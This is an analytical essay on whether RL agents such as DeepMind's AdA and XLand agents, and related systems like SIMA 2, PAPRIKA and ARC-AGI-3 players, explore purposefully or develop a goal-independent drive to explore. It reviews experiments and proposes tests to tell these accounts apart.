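All of this work is older than AdA. It makes a belief state in AdA more plausible, but XLand 2.0 has no known optimal solution to compare AdA with, and DeepMind didn't train AdA to convergence. To look for a belief state, one could train a classifier on the Same Signature tasks to guess from AdA's memory which of the four tasks it is playing. If AdA has one, the classifier should be right a quarter of the time at the first step and more often after each informative result.

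Even a clear belief state wouldn't show whether AdA chooses its actions to test those beliefs. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* also shows how to train Thompson samplers, which in this setting draw one hypothesis and act as if it were true. A Thompson sampler learns from the results of its actions, but it never acts just to find out which hypothesis is right.

Two tests could get closer to an answer. DeepMind already has the tasks for one of them, because Wrong Pair Disappears also exists in a version that hides only the objects:

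touching(?1, ?2) → black cube

touching(?3, ?2) → nothing

Suppose there are five different objects, which make ten pairs, and the player sees one pair vanish. If both rules are completely hidden, any of the other nine pairs could be the right one. In the version above, the two rules share object ?2, so the right pair must contain exactly one of the two objects that vanished, which leaves six pairs. An agent that reasons from the rules should stop trying the three pairs that contain neither object, while one that only avoids the failed pair should keep trying all nine. The pairs AdA tries next would show whether it draws conclusions from a failed experiment.

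The other test would show whether AdA chooses an experiment for its information. Suppose the player needs a black cube and sees these rules:

touching(?1, purple cube) → black cube

touching(?2, purple cube) → nothing

touching(?1, black pyramid) → purple sphere

The player knows that ?1 is either a yellow sphere or a purple pyramid and that ?2 is the other. There are two of each, but only one purple cube. If the player guesses, it destroys the purple cube half the time. If it first touches the black pyramid with a yellow sphere, it finds out which object is ?1 without risking the purple cube, and then it can always succeed.

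The purple sphere is useless, so an agent that only tries to make the black cube has no reason to create it. A Thompson sampler and a player that tries the two direct solutions in a fixed order would both go straight for the purple cube. A player that tests hypotheses should check the black pyramid first. This check doubles the chance of success, so at AdA's discount, and counting only the current trial, it is worth making if it takes less than about nine seconds. But AdA could have learned to make such checks out of habit if they were often useful in training, so the test would need a pattern of rules that the training tasks didn't contain.

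## Games with unstated goals or other kinds of reward

Both DeepMind agents received their goal in every task, so their scores don't show whether an agent trained this way could find out what earns reward. Later projects test parts of this question, some by hiding the goal and others by rewarding the agent for something other than the state of a scene. Most change only some of the conditions, so it matters which of the objects, rules, goal or form of reward were new in each test.

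### Hidden goals on a grid

DeepMind hasn't released XLand. *XLand-MiniGrid* (Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues, 2023) is an open version in which the player moves around a grid, sees only nearby tiles and carries one object at a time. Production rules and dead ends work much as they do in AdA's tasks.

Unlike AdA, the main agent here sees neither the rules nor the goal. It trains with RL², so it has to infer the goal from the rewards it collects over repeated trials. The simplest set of tasks has only a goal and a few objects, with no production rules. With five objects, the goal might be to hold one, stand next to one, or put two side by side, which gives 5 + 5 + 10 = 20 possible goals. Picking up an object also means standing next to it, so a player that remembers its results needs at most 5 pick-ups and 10 pairings to find the goal.

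To test generalisation, the team trained agents on only these three types of goal, with about 300,000 tasks in each set, and tested them on 4,096 tasks with other types of goal. The agents got 25 trials per task. A large gap remained between training and test scores, even on the tasks without rules. The goal types were new in this test, but the team held out no types of rule, and the form of the reward stayed the same.

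The new goals weren't very unusual. Eight of the environment's 11 other goal types are directional versions of "next to", such as one object directly above another. This helps explain the failure, because an agent trained on plain nearness has good reason to give up on a pair of objects that earned no reward when it put them together. Under a directional goal, it may have had the right pair on the wrong side, which would happen three times out of four if it chose the side at random. The agent would then have to retry a pair that it could always correctly rule out in training.

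Directional goals are also harder than goals that only require nearness. A player that knows the right pair and tries each side at most once needs 2.5 attempts on average to meet a directional goal, but only one to meet a nearness goal. The test scores would therefore be lower even if the directional goals were familiar. Comparing the agent with one trained on these goals would show how much of the gap comes from novelty.

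The agent's memory may be another problem. It uses a plain recurrent network, the kind that failed to adapt in DeepMind's comparison for AdA. It scored far below the optimum even when training included every type of goal. Training on the most varied tasks for a trillion steps, ten times as many as AdA, didn't fix this. Nikulin and colleagues also trained an agent that does see the goal and rules. It could solve simple new tasks, but its 20th-percentile score was near zero. These tasks are therefore hard for reasons besides the hidden goal, and the experiment is weak evidence about whether a stronger agent could discover new kinds of goal.

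### Imitating agents that are still learning

An agent might also learn to explore by imitation. In *XLand-100B*, Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues (2024) trained reinforcement learning agents on 28,876 XLand-MiniGrid tasks and recorded 2.5 billion attempts. They then used Algorithm Distillation, which trains a transformer to predict the next action in such records. Each record runs from clumsy early play to skilled late play, so a network that has learned the pattern should improve as its own record of a new task grows, although nothing in its training rewards it for exploring or reaching goals.

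The team tested the transformer on 1,024 unseen tasks, for 500 attempts each, without showing it the goal or rules. When trained on a smaller dataset of tasks without production rules, it raised its average return from about 0.28 to 0.4 over those attempts. The agents that had produced this dataset finished with an average of 0.92 on their own tasks, so the transformer closed about a fifth of the gap between its initial return and theirs. This took hundreds of attempts, whereas AdA needs only a handful. When trained on the full dataset, the transformer improved faster but reached a similar final return.

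These test tasks were new combinations of familiar goals and rules from the same generator. The transformer did badly on tasks with many rules even when it had trained on those same tasks, so novelty wasn't the main obstacle.

A second method, the Decision-Pretrained Transformer, didn't adapt at all. It learns to predict the best action from past experiences in no particular order. Nikulin and colleagues traced the failure to partial observation, using a small game with an invisible key and an invisible door. Shuffled experiences don't show whether the agent has already found the key in the current attempt, so the network has no basis for choosing whether to search for the key or the door. When the team added a signal for having found the key, the method worked. Exploring for a hidden goal apparently requires a memory of the order of events as well as the events themselves.

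### One goal and many bodies

*Kinetix* (Matthews, Beukman et al., 2024) fixes the goal and varies the physical problem, roughly the reverse of XLand. Each level is a two-dimensional scene built from circles, polygons, joints and thrusters. It might be a walking robot, a pinball table or a car in front of a gap. The agent controls every motor and thruster. It earns 1 point if a green shape touches a blue one and loses 1 if the green shape touches a red one, and either event ends the level.

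The agent trained for 5 billion steps on randomly generated levels. The level generator rejected any level that would be solved even if the agent did nothing. The training method then favoured levels with a high value of *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the agent's success rate. This value is 0.25 for a level the agent solves half the time, 0.09 for one it solves 10% or 90% of the time, and 0 for one it always or never solves.

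The researchers tested the agent on 74 human-designed levels. It had never trained on them, though the generator could in principle have produced them. The agent solved most of the small levels on the first attempt and a number of the medium-sized ones, but progress on the large levels was slow and uneven. The bodies and layouts were new to the agent, but it had trained with the same physics, goal and form of reward.

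In this experiment, the agent also sees the position, speed and other properties of every part, and the team gave it no memory because it doesn't need any. Since nothing in a level is hidden, the agent's success can't be evidence that it explores within an attempt. Kinetix is more informative about exploration during training, when the agent has to come across a good behaviour before reinforcement learning can strengthen it.

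In a level called Car-Ramp, a car has to back away from its target to gain enough speed to jump a gap. Besides the point for success, training pays a small reward for getting closer:

κ(dₜ − dₜ₊₁)

Here d is the distance between the green and blue shapes, and κ is a constant. Backing away makes the reward negative. The car recovers this loss if it makes the jump, because undiscounted rewards add up to κ times the total reduction in distance, whatever the route. But an agent that backs away and then fails gets less total reward than one that drives to the edge and waits.

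An agent trained on Car-Ramp from scratch never reached the target in a billion steps. The general agent reached it in about 5% of attempts without having seen the level. At that rate, 100 attempts have a more than 99% chance of including at least one success, so further training had successes to learn from, and the agent soon solved the level reliably. The 2021 XLand agent benefited in a similar way from its extra half hour of training. Broad training can help an agent find behaviour that its new reward discourages at first, but Matthews and colleagues stress that this is the exception and occurred on only 2 of the 74 levels.

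### SIMA 2 in games it hadn't played

SIMA 2 works in worlds that nobody designed as a task space for agents. Google DeepMind built it from Gemini Flash-Lite, a language model that also processes images, and trained it mostly on recordings of people playing commercial video games, then with reinforcement learning (SIMA Team, 2025, *SIMA 2*). The agent sees the screen, operates a keyboard and mouse, and follows instructions such as "Gather wood".

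The team kept several games out of training and measured success rates in two of them, ASKA and Minecraft. ASKA is about building a Viking village. In Minecraft, the team used 50 types of task. SIMA 2 beat SIMA 1 by over 10% in each game (presumably percentage points, as SIMA 1 could do very little in either). It completed 26 of the 50 types of Minecraft task, while SIMA 1 completed two. The team also tested people who knew video games but had never played these two. On their first attempts at a selection of the tasks, they succeeded about 19% of the time in Minecraft and 32% in ASKA.

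The images, menus and game mechanics were new to SIMA 2, but it knew many of the activities from other games, such as gathering resources, crafting tools and fighting enemies. The instruction also always stated what to achieve. SIMA 2 could draw on what Gemini had learned about Minecraft from other sources, which makes it hard to attribute success in Minecraft to exploration. Such knowledge isn't sufficient by itself, since without the gameplay training Gemini Flash-Lite completed only 3.2% of tasks across the ten training environments and the larger Gemini Pro 7.0%. ASKA is a better test of exploration in this respect because it came out only in 2024.

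The SIMA Team reports that when people failed, they were more likely to have run out of time, while SIMA 2 failed because it explored poorly. The team gives no breakdown of the failures, but the observation suggests that SIMA 2 mainly carried over its skills at recognising things and acting on them.

The team also tried SIMA 2 in photorealistic worlds generated by another model, Genie 3. The agent could often walk to a place or object named in the instruction. These worlds looked substantially different from its training environments, but the task differed much less.

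In a further experiment, the reward came instead from a Gemini model that rated a video of each attempt from 0 to 100. Another Gemini model set the tasks. SIMA 2 initially reached the pass mark of 50 on fewer than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks in ASKA. After several rounds of training on its own rated attempts, it passed them all. When it practised in generated cities, it also improved on most test tasks in generated natural landscapes.

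This form of reward doesn't favour exploration for its own sake. The rating takes account of "directedness", which means avoiding unnecessary actions. Some of the earlier training examples also show the agent keeping still after it has finished, and some tests limit how much it may do after success. This training directly teaches the agent not to wander, so if it stays put when exploring is useless, that is only weak evidence of what training on varied goals does by itself.

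### Language models that get rewarded for finding out

XLand's goals can't pay a player for learning something. Many of the tasks that Tajwar, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Training a Generally Curious Agent*, used to train language models pay for little else. They call their method PAPRIKA. It uses ten groups of text tasks, including these:

| Task group | What the model has to find out | Maximum turns |
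|---|---|---|
| Twenty questions | A secret topic | 20 |
| Wordle | A five-letter word | 6 |
| Mastermind | A four-digit code | 12 |
| Cellular automata | The rule that turns one row of cells into the next | 6 |
| Best-arm selection | Which slot machine pays most | 21 |

For each training task, the model plays several times with settings that encourage variety. The researchers pair the attempt that succeeds in the fewest turns with a random attempt that failed or took much longer. Training then makes the actions in the better attempt more likely relative to those in the other. If the model guesses "apple" after 6 questions in one game and after 15 in another, it learns to prefer the 6 questions. The model needs information to succeed and good questions to get it quickly, so this training comes very close to rewarding exploration directly.

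Best-arm selection shows how the form of the reward can change how long an agent should explore. In an ordinary bandit task, the player keeps its winnings, so it loses 8 points on average if it pulls a machine with an average reward of 0.1 ten times instead of one with an average reward of 0.9. It should therefore soon settle on one machine. In the PAPRIKA version, those pulls don't lower the model's score as long as it names the right machine at the end, so it should keep gathering useful information until its turns run out.

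PAPRIKA also chooses which groups of tasks to practise, based on the standard deviation of the model's scores on a task divided by their mean. For a task that the model either solves or fails, with success rate *p*, this is √((1 − *p*)/*p*), which equals 0.33 at 90% success, 1 at 50% and 3 at 10%. Kinetix treats success rates of 10% and 90% alike, whereas PAPRIKA strongly favours tasks that the model rarely solves, where better questions should help most.

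Tajwar and colleagues test transfer by leaving whole groups of tasks out of the training. They report that training improves performance on unseen tasks, and that the better decision-making often carries over to the groups left out. Both the rules and what the model must find out are new in such a test, so it is a bigger step than a new XLand goal. The form of the reward changes less, because every group gives a single score at the end. All ten groups also require the model to collect information, and the model knows what each task is. The underlying language model has presumably read about Wordle and twenty questions, so "unseen" refers only to the extra training.

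The result therefore supports the idea that the model has a general skill of gathering information when a task calls for it. Testing whether it also gathers information when that's pointless would require a different sort of task. For example, one could reveal the secret word at the start of twenty questions and see whether the model still asks anything before answering. A similar test in XLand would start the agent right beside its purple sphere.

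*Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) applies the approach behind AdA to language models, in a framework called LaMer. On Minesweeper, the model trained with meta-reinforcement learning succeeded more often and varied its play more than the model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning.

Meta-reinforcement learning may have preserved more of the base model's varied play than ordinary reinforcement learning did, rather than creating exploration as the title suggests. Varied play isn't necessarily purposeful exploration, though the higher success rate suggests that the variety did no harm. Both models trained on Minesweeper, so the comparison is about how to train for a known game and doesn't involve a new goal or kind of reward.

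### ARC-AGI-3

The PAPRIKA tasks tell the model what it's trying to do. In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a set of games played on a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) specifies that the player never receives instructions or an objective, and counts exploration and goal-setting among the abilities the games test. The player has to discover the controls, the rules and what counts as winning. The objects are also unfamiliar, and a player succeeds by completing levels rather than by keeping a condition true.

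The scoring compares the number of actions with that of people playing for the first time. *Schema* (2026) gives the formula for a game with L levels, of which the player completes the first k:

score = min( Σₗ₌₁ᵏ l / Σₗ₌₁ᴸ l , Σₗ₌₁ᵏ l · min(1.15, (hₗ/aₗ)²) / Σₗ₌₁ᴸ l )

Here hₗ and aₗ are the numbers of actions that the human baseline and the player need to complete level l. Matching the human baseline earns full credit for the level, taking twice as many actions earns 25%, and ten times as many earns 1%. According to *VISTA* (2026), a player can earn up to 115% on a level by using fewer actions than the baseline, but the score for the whole game can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed.

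Squaring the ratio of human actions to the player's actions increases the penalty for exploration. If people need 40 actions for a level, a player that explores for 40 actions and then solves it in 20 gets (40/60)² = 44% of the credit. An agent that explored for its own sake would do badly, so a high score is evidence of efficient exploration.

The scoring also gives later levels more weight. The 25 public games have 183 levels in total, or about seven each. In a seven-level game, the first level accounts for 1/28 of the score, about 4%, and the last for a quarter. The first level, where the player knows least about the goal, therefore counts least, although the player must complete it to score at all. Later levels add new elements but keep much of what came before, so most of the score depends on reusing and adding to what the player has already learned.

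An earlier preview penalized trial and error less. According to *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025), the preview had six games and ranked players by levels completed, using the number of actions only to break ties. The time limit allowed up to 96,000 steps in a single game. A program could win by trying an enormous number of moves without any idea of the goal, which would score almost nothing under the current formula.

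People can complete all of the games. Frontier models could do hardly anything with them at first. The ARC Prize Foundation's own paper put Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview in the lead with 0.37% in March 2026, and its April revision gave the top score as 0.50%, for Claude Opus 4.6. In *Claude Opus 5* (2026), the foundation reported 30.16% for that model in July. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), it reported 62.7% in September. If a player completed every level with the same ratio of actions to the human baseline, 30.16% would mean about 1.8 times as many actions as people need, and 62.7% about 1.3 times. (Real scores mix quick, slow and unfinished levels.)

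GPT-6 Astra also scored 99.9% on the same day with a different harness, the software that passes observations to the model, carries out its actions and manages its memory. The 62.7% comes from the foundation's Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, so it is the fair figure for comparing models. The 99.9% comes from a harness that uses features OpenAI designed to manage the model's context, its working record of the game, and is closer to what the complete system can do.

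Astra's scores on the two harnesses differed by 37 points, which shows how much exploration depends on keeping track of earlier results. AdA's scores depended on its memory in the same way. The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* (2026), goes a bit far, because Astra already did twice as well on the Standard harness as Claude Opus 5 did in July, and nobody has shown that the other harness would help a weaker model as much.

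In *Twin* (2026), an agent builds an explicit model of the game and plans inside it. The model can predict what a move will do, but planning also requires a goal, and the paper identifies inferring that goal as the remaining difficulty. An agent can therefore understand how a game works without knowing how to win it. AdA did not face this problem because it was given the goal of each task.

*DiG-bench* (2026) rewrote five of the public games as text, keeping the logic as close to the original as possible, and Gemini 3.1 Pro cleared every level without seeing the rules. The model's preview version had scored 0.37% on the visual benchmark. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the text result counts cleared levels while the visual score squares efficiency, and the text versions lost some of the spatial logic. Even so, Gemini's low score can't be due only to a failure to discover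 unstated goals. It probably also had trouble interpreting the grid.

The high scores of 2026 show that current systems can work out the goal of an unfamiliar game in about as few actions as people need, but they don't show where this ability comes from. Unlike the DeepMind agents, which trained from scratch on XLand's kind of goals, these models learned from vast amounts of human writing before any training on tasks, and they can apply what people have written about games, puzzles and experiments. To attribute their exploration to training on varied goals, one would have to compare versions of the same model with and without that training.

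## Whether exploration became independent of the trained goals

Good scores in new games can't show whether an agent's exploration has become goal-independent, meaning that the agent explores even when exploring doesn't serve its current goal.

### Three claims

1. Exploration serves new goals of the kind the agent trained on. A hard example would be to bring the black cube near the yellow pyramid and keep both out of an opponent's sight, when the pyramid is on a floor that the agent hasn't visited yet. The combination may be new, but the agent still earns a point for each timestep in which the scene is right.
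2. Exploration serves goals with an unrelated kind of reward. Suppose the agent earns a single point for touching the black cube and then the purple sphere, in that order. No arrangement of the scene earns anything, so the usual strategy of making a condition true and keeping it true is useless.
3. Exploration occurs when it serves no current goal, or even at that goal's expense. Suppose the goal is to be near the purple sphere, the agent starts right beside it, and the rest of the arena is behind a wall. The agent should stand still. With a discount of 0.99 per timestep and plenty of time left, 20 steps out of range would cost it about 18% of its expected discounted reward.

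DeepMind's held-out tasks support the first claim well, since both agents scored on most of them. The second claim has been tested less, and agents trained on a grid version of XLand did poorly when the type of goal changed. The 2021 agent couldn't deliberately attempt the cube-then-sphere task, because its goal input can't describe the task and its policy never receives the reward. AdA does receive its previous reward, so it could in principle find out what earned the point.

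The third claim doesn't follow from the other two, because an ideal explorer could handle every kind of reward without ever taking a useless step. Conversely, an agent that throws objects around whenever it is stuck might explore uselessly and still fail the cube-then-sphere task, because throwing things doesn't reveal that the order matters. The worry that useful sub-goals turn into standing drives is about the third claim.

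### From many goals to a general drive

The argument that training on many goals produces such a drive has four steps:

1. Exploring helped on most training tasks.
2. The network uses the same mechanism to explore under all of its goals.
3. Uncertainty triggers this mechanism, whatever the goal is.
4. The agent will therefore explore under any goal, including one that exploring doesn't serve.

The way DeepMind made its worlds supports the first step. Stooke and colleagues evolved many of them alongside an agent whose only goal was to be near a yellow cube. They added a new world to that agent's training set if it scored in at least one but fewer than half of its 100 attempts there. This favoured worlds where the cube was possible but not easy to find, and the team drew on these worlds for the main agents' tasks. As the main training went on, the task filter also selected tasks in which more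 predicates had to change before the agent could score.

Exploring usually helped only until the agent met its goal, so training also gave it a lot of practice at stopping. In some handwritten tasks, it did stop. In hide and seek, the fourth-generation agent searched the whole world for its co-player and stood still once the co-player was in view. In King of the Hill, fourth- and fifth-generation agents stayed on the hilltop once they got there. The agents could therefore have learned to explore only until the goal holds, rather than in all circumstances.

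The design of the 2021 network gives some support to the second step. Its memory receives the image and information about the agent's body, but not the goal. An attention module later uses the goal to select relevant information from the memory. Because the same memory has to serve every goal, it would be natural for the network to develop a common way of searching.

But the policy gets the memory's contents only after this selection, so the network could still have learned different search routines for different goals. The agents' behaviour is also less uniform than the argument requires. The 2021 agent experimented with objects but not with a co-player that followed it. AdA readily tried combinations of objects but kept taking the same wrong path in a navigation task. Separate habits would explain this better than a single mechanism.

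The main support for the third step is Stooke and colleagues' suggestion that the agent may experiment as a fallback. A fallback would depend on the agent being stuck, which can happen under any goal.

The three-cubes attempt fits this view poorly. If uncertainty alone triggered the reshuffling, the agent should have continued, but it stopped while it still seemed unsure of success. An agent next to its purple sphere may also know very little about the rest of the arena. If it stays there anyway, ignorance in general isn't enough to trigger exploration. The trigger would have to be uncertainty about how to reach the goal, and that uncertainty depends on the goal.

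Another of the team's recorded attempts shows how closely the 2021 agent's estimates depend on its goal. The agent could score in three ways, including putting a black pyramid on an orange floor or near a yellow sphere. It couldn't see the sphere at first, so it headed for the floor. When it saw the sphere about 2.5 seconds in, its estimate for that option rose sharply, and it took the pyramid there instead. The agent made good use of an object it hadn't been looking for, but the sphere was valuable only because the goal mentioned it.

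The paper's remark that the agent seeks out another player "irrespective of its goal" is ambiguous, but "its" probably refers to the other player, because the next item in the same list describes the agent tagging players who hold a relevant object "irrespective of that player's intention". The remark is therefore probably not evidence of goal-independent exploration either.

Even if the first three steps hold, the fourth requires the mechanism to keep working when it reduces reward. Training on ordinary reward weakens any behaviour that reliably loses points in situations the agent meets often. A drive to explore could survive this only if exploring lost few points, if the situations where it lost points were rare in training, or if the network couldn't tell them apart from situations where exploring helped.

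### Exploring only as far as it pays

On a rival account, the agents explore only to the extent that exploring increased their reward in the training tasks. *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* supplied the general theory, and *Exploration in Approximate Hyper-State Space for Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2020) states the consequence for exploration: an optimal agent takes actions that gather information "if and only if" they lead to higher expected long-term returns.

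*Exploration in Approximate Hyper-State Space for Meta Reinforcement Learning* also separates two kinds of exploration. Task-exploration is what the trained agent does to learn about a new task, while meta-exploration is the search for good strategies during training. Reward lost during meta-exploration doesn't matter, because its only purpose is to gather useful training data.

The first two generations of the 2021 agent trained on self reward-play, a reward that aided meta-exploration. Some of the behaviour it taught could have survived in later generations as a habit. If the final agent explored even when exploring served no goal, the cause could be this habit rather than training on many goals. AdA never had such a reward, so the same behaviour in AdA would be better evidence that training on many goals causes it.

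DeepMind's two papers lean towards different accounts of why the agents explore. Stooke and colleagues describe behaviours that are generally applicable "rather than optimal for any specific task", which fits exploration as a broad habit. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* notes that AdA's kind of training can converge to Bayes-optimal behaviour, which fits exploration as a means to the trained goal. Neither paper claims that its agent explores when doing so works against its goal.

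Results from other meta-reinforcement learning agents mostly favour the rival account. A general drive to explore should make agents explore too much, but *First-Explore, then Exploit* set out to fix agents that explore too little when exploring means giving up early reward. If ordinary training can't get agents to give up early reward for a larger total, it seems less likely to make them give up reward for no gain. This comparison isn't conclusive, because those agents trained on far less varied tasks than XLand's.

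Rentschler and Roberts trained a bandit agent without credit for later trials, and it still explored, which fits the rival account less well. They averaged the results over 1,000 runs, so this is unlikely to be due to chance. But the agent was uncertain about which arm earned more reward, and it needed to find that out to achieve its goal. The experiment therefore doesn't show an agent exploring when there is nothing useful to learn.

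The two accounts are closer than they seem, because a trained network only approximates the optimal agent. Suppose exploring gains 5 points on average in nine tasks out of ten and loses 20 in the tenth. An agent that can recognize the tenth kind of task should explore only in the others, but one that can't should explore every time, for an average gain of 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 20 = 2.5 points. In a tenth of its tasks, the second agent would explore even though this works against its goal, because exploring raised its average score in training. The rival account therefore allows some useless exploration, as long as it comes from confusing one situation with another.

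This suggests a way to tell the two accounts apart. If the agent merely confuses situations, it should stop exploring uselessly once it is obvious that the goal holds and that moving would lose points. If it has a drive to explore, it should continue even then, at least when exploring would lose only a few points.

### A new goal halfway through

Stooke and colleagues ran one experiment in which information that didn't help with the current goal could help later. They used 500 test tasks with one-predicate goals and a co-player that never moves. Each attempt lasted 1,350 steps instead of the usual 900. For the first 450 steps, about a minute of play, the agent had one goal, and the team ignored its score. Then the goal changed, and the agent had the remaining 900 steps to score under the new one. In training, the goal had never changed during an attempt.

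For comparison, the team wiped the agent's memory when the goal changed, so it was effectively starting a new attempt. The agent that kept its memory scored almost exactly the same. The team reasonably takes this as a sign of robustness, because an agent that had become committed to its first goal, or confused by the change, would have done worse.

The result is more surprising when we consider the agent that kept its memory, because it had already spent a minute in the world. If it had looked around more than its first goal required, it should often have known where the objects in the second goal were. Suppose (with invented numbers) that meeting the second goal takes 200 steps from scratch and 80 if the agent remembers where the object is. The agent then scores about 700 points without the memory and 820 with it. If it had seen the right object in a third of the tasks, its average score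 should rise by 40 points.

A gain of that size should be detectable. If scores vary between tasks with a standard deviation of 250 points, the average over 500 tasks has a standard error of about 11 points, and the difference between two independent averages has a standard error of about 16. The similarity of the scores suggests that earlier experience gave little advantage, at least on average.

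The simplest explanation is that the agent saw little that it didn't need. It may have met its first goal quickly and then stayed where it was, exactly as an agent that explores only for its goal should do. This would count against a strong general drive. But several other explanations are possible:

- The agent may have seen the right objects and forgotten them, since in training it never needed them for a second goal. The design of the memory makes this somewhat less likely. Because the memory doesn't receive the goal, it can't easily tell which objects will matter, so it has some reason to keep track of all of them. However, the agent's movements give away a good deal about the goal, and the memory is fairly small, with two layers of 256 units.
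- The memory may have helped in some ways and hurt in others. An agent that kept its memory had to use it for 1,350 steps, although training attempts always ended after 900. Any loss from this could have cancelled out the benefit of knowing the world.
- There may have been little to gain. Some new goals may have held already when they were introduced, especially negated ones such as "don't hold the yellow cube". In other tasks, the right object may have been in plain view.

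The last explanation would be easy to check by looking only at tasks where the object had been in view earlier but was out of sight when the goal changed. If the agent still gained nothing from its memory, it either hadn't stored the location or couldn't use it.

A variation on this experiment would test the third claim more directly. The agent's first goal could already be met at the start, for example because the agent starts beside its purple sphere, and its second goal could require an object behind the wall. An agent with a general drive to explore would look behind the wall before the goal changed, and should then find the object sooner than a copy with its memory wiped, whereas an agent that explored only for its current goal would know nothing about the object when the goal changed.

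### A tendency that didn't pay

In another of the team's experiments, agents' tendency to avoid conflict with other players grew during training, even though it didn't raise their score in the game used to measure it. A general drive to explore could develop in a similar way.

In this game, the agent scores by putting either of two spheres on a particular floor, while its co-player's goal is to have a specific one of them on a different floor. Both spheres are equally far from the agent's target floor, so its only reason to prefer one is to avoid interfering with the co-player. Stooke and colleagues used the 13 saved copies of the fifth-generation agent from the hide-and-seek study, in the same pairings.

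Later copies chose the uncontested sphere more often. When a copy played against itself, this made little difference to its score. Early copies didn't avoid conflict, and their scores fell as their opponents became more experienced.

This looks like a habit learned from training on other games, and Stooke and colleagues attribute it entirely to the changing mix of training tasks. From the third generation on, the task filter selected stronger co-players and more competitive games. In such games, fighting over an object often wastes time, so the agent would have scored higher by leaving it to the other player. The agent can't see its co-player's goal and may rely on a rough cue, such as which sphere the co-player is heading for. It would then avoid conflict whenever the cue appeared, even when this didn't raise its score.

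The result therefore shows that a behaviour can spread to a game where it doesn't increase reward, which is one premise of the argument for a general drive. But the agent lost no reward by avoiding conflict, so it wasn't sacrificing its goal, and training doesn't remove tendencies that don't reduce reward.

The early copies' falling scores don't show that avoiding conflict was useful either, because later opponents may have been better at carrying spheres and winning fights over them. To separate the two effects, one could force an experienced copy to take the contested sphere and see whether its score falls against the same opponents.

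The agent's tendency to cooperate also depended on its opponent in an XLand version of Chicken, a game in which each player can either cooperate or try to dominate the other. With more training, the agent cooperated more often with a copy of itself, but it tended to dominate copies saved very early in training. Stooke and colleagues suggest that cooperation works only if both players are capable of it. A tendency to explore could likewise depend on circumstances.

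If exploration follows this pattern, it is most likely to become independent of goals where it doesn't reduce reward. An agent whose goal is to *hold* the purple sphere can carry it around the arena without losing reward. One whose goal is to be *near* the sphere has to stay close to it, unless it picks the sphere up. Comparing how much the agent wanders under each goal, with the sphere fixed in place for the "near" goal, would show whether it explores when doing so doesn't reduce its reward and whether it stops when it does.

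### Tests that would decide

The most direct test starts with the goal already satisfied and measures how far the agent travels and how many irrelevant objects it handles. Two of AdA's probe tasks, Don't Act and Don't Peek, have roughly this form, because the player earns reward from the start and loses it by interfering. The first trial is the most informative, since AdA could have learned from a mistake by the second. A low score alone wouldn't show a drive to explore, because an agent can also knock into things by accident. Its movements would need to be compared with those in an identical room where it can touch everything without losing reward.

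DeepMind's maps of the 2021 agent's network activity could help exclude movements that only check whether the goal is met. Researchers could count only exploration that occurs while this activity indicates success.

Making interaction reduce the agent's reward would show how much reward the agent is willing to give up to interact. AdA's probe task Push, Don't Lift has a suitable mechanism. Two hidden rules destroy any object that the player lifts, so the player has to push objects with its body. In this test, the rules should be visible so that the agent doesn't have to experiment to learn what lifting does. Suppose AdA is earning a point per timestep, and lifting an irrelevant pyramid would make its goal fail for the rest of the trial. AdA would lose 225 points by lifting it with 30 seconds left, and 15 points with 2 seconds left. An agent that explores only for its goal shouldn't lift the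 pyramid in either case. If AdA left it alone when it would lose 225 points but often lifted it when it would lose 15, this would be evidence of a weak drive to explore independently of its goal, provided that AdA reads the rules correctly.

A constant reward removes the price altogether. The 2021 goal language can express this with a goal such as "be near the purple sphere or don't be near it", which always pays, or with "be near it and don't be near it", which never does. Such trivial goals would be useful here, because different explanations make different predictions:

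| Explanation | Goal always pays | Goal never pays | Goal holds, but wandering loses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explores only when it raises the return | No prediction | No prediction | Stays |
| Explores when its goal seems unmet | Stays | Explores | Stays |
| Explores whenever its surroundings are unfamiliar | Explores | Explores | Explores if the cost is low enough |

The theory of the optimal agent makes no prediction in the first two cases because every policy gets the same reward. Wandering under a goal that always gives reward would therefore be compatible with the rival account, but a fallback for unmet goals wouldn't explain it. The agent would also have to recognise that the goal always gives reward, which it may not do if it has never trained on a goal of this form.

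Results from masking the goal would be hard to interpret because neither agent trained with a blank goal input, so odd behaviour might only show that the network can't process it. One could hide the goal for the first 30 seconds and then reveal it. Looking around during that time would help an agent that expected a goal to arrive. These agents never learned to expect this, so an organised search of the arena would reflect a more general habit. A copy that acts at random would provide a baseline for ordinary wandering.

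AdA allows another test because its input includes the number of trials left and the time until the last one. The third trial of a three-trial episode can follow the same history as the third trial of an eight-trial episode. A discovery made in that trial can still be useful in five more trials if the episode has eight, but only in the rest of the current trial if it has three. DeepMind ran AdA with both numbers of trials, so it could compare how many new combinations AdA tries in each case. If AdA explores only when doing so increases its reward, it should try fewer new combinations when the third trial is the last.

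If AdA tried equally many in both cases, that wouldn't necessarily mean it has a drive to explore. When trials last 300 steps, AdA's discount reduces a reward one trial away to 5% of its full value, so AdA has little reason to behave differently in the last trial of such tasks. The comparison would be most informative in tasks with short trials, after AdA has found a good solution.

None of these tests would show that training on *many goals* had caused the exploration. That would require training otherwise identical agents on, say, 100, 10,000 and 1,000,000 goals and measuring how much each explores when its own goal already holds. If the argument for a general drive is right, useless exploration should increase with the number of goals, because exploring is then the behaviour that the tasks have in common. DeepMind already has agents trained on pools of 50,000 and 500,000 games, which could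 be tested first without training new ones, although the pools also differ in their number of worlds.

Another experiment could train one group of agents only on tasks in which they have to search before they can score, and a second group on those tasks plus many in which the goal is already met at the start and moving around loses points. If exploration depends on what was rewarded in training, the second group should learn to stand still in new tasks of the latter kind. That explanation would be hard to defend if the agents kept exploring and losing points after extensive practice at standing still.
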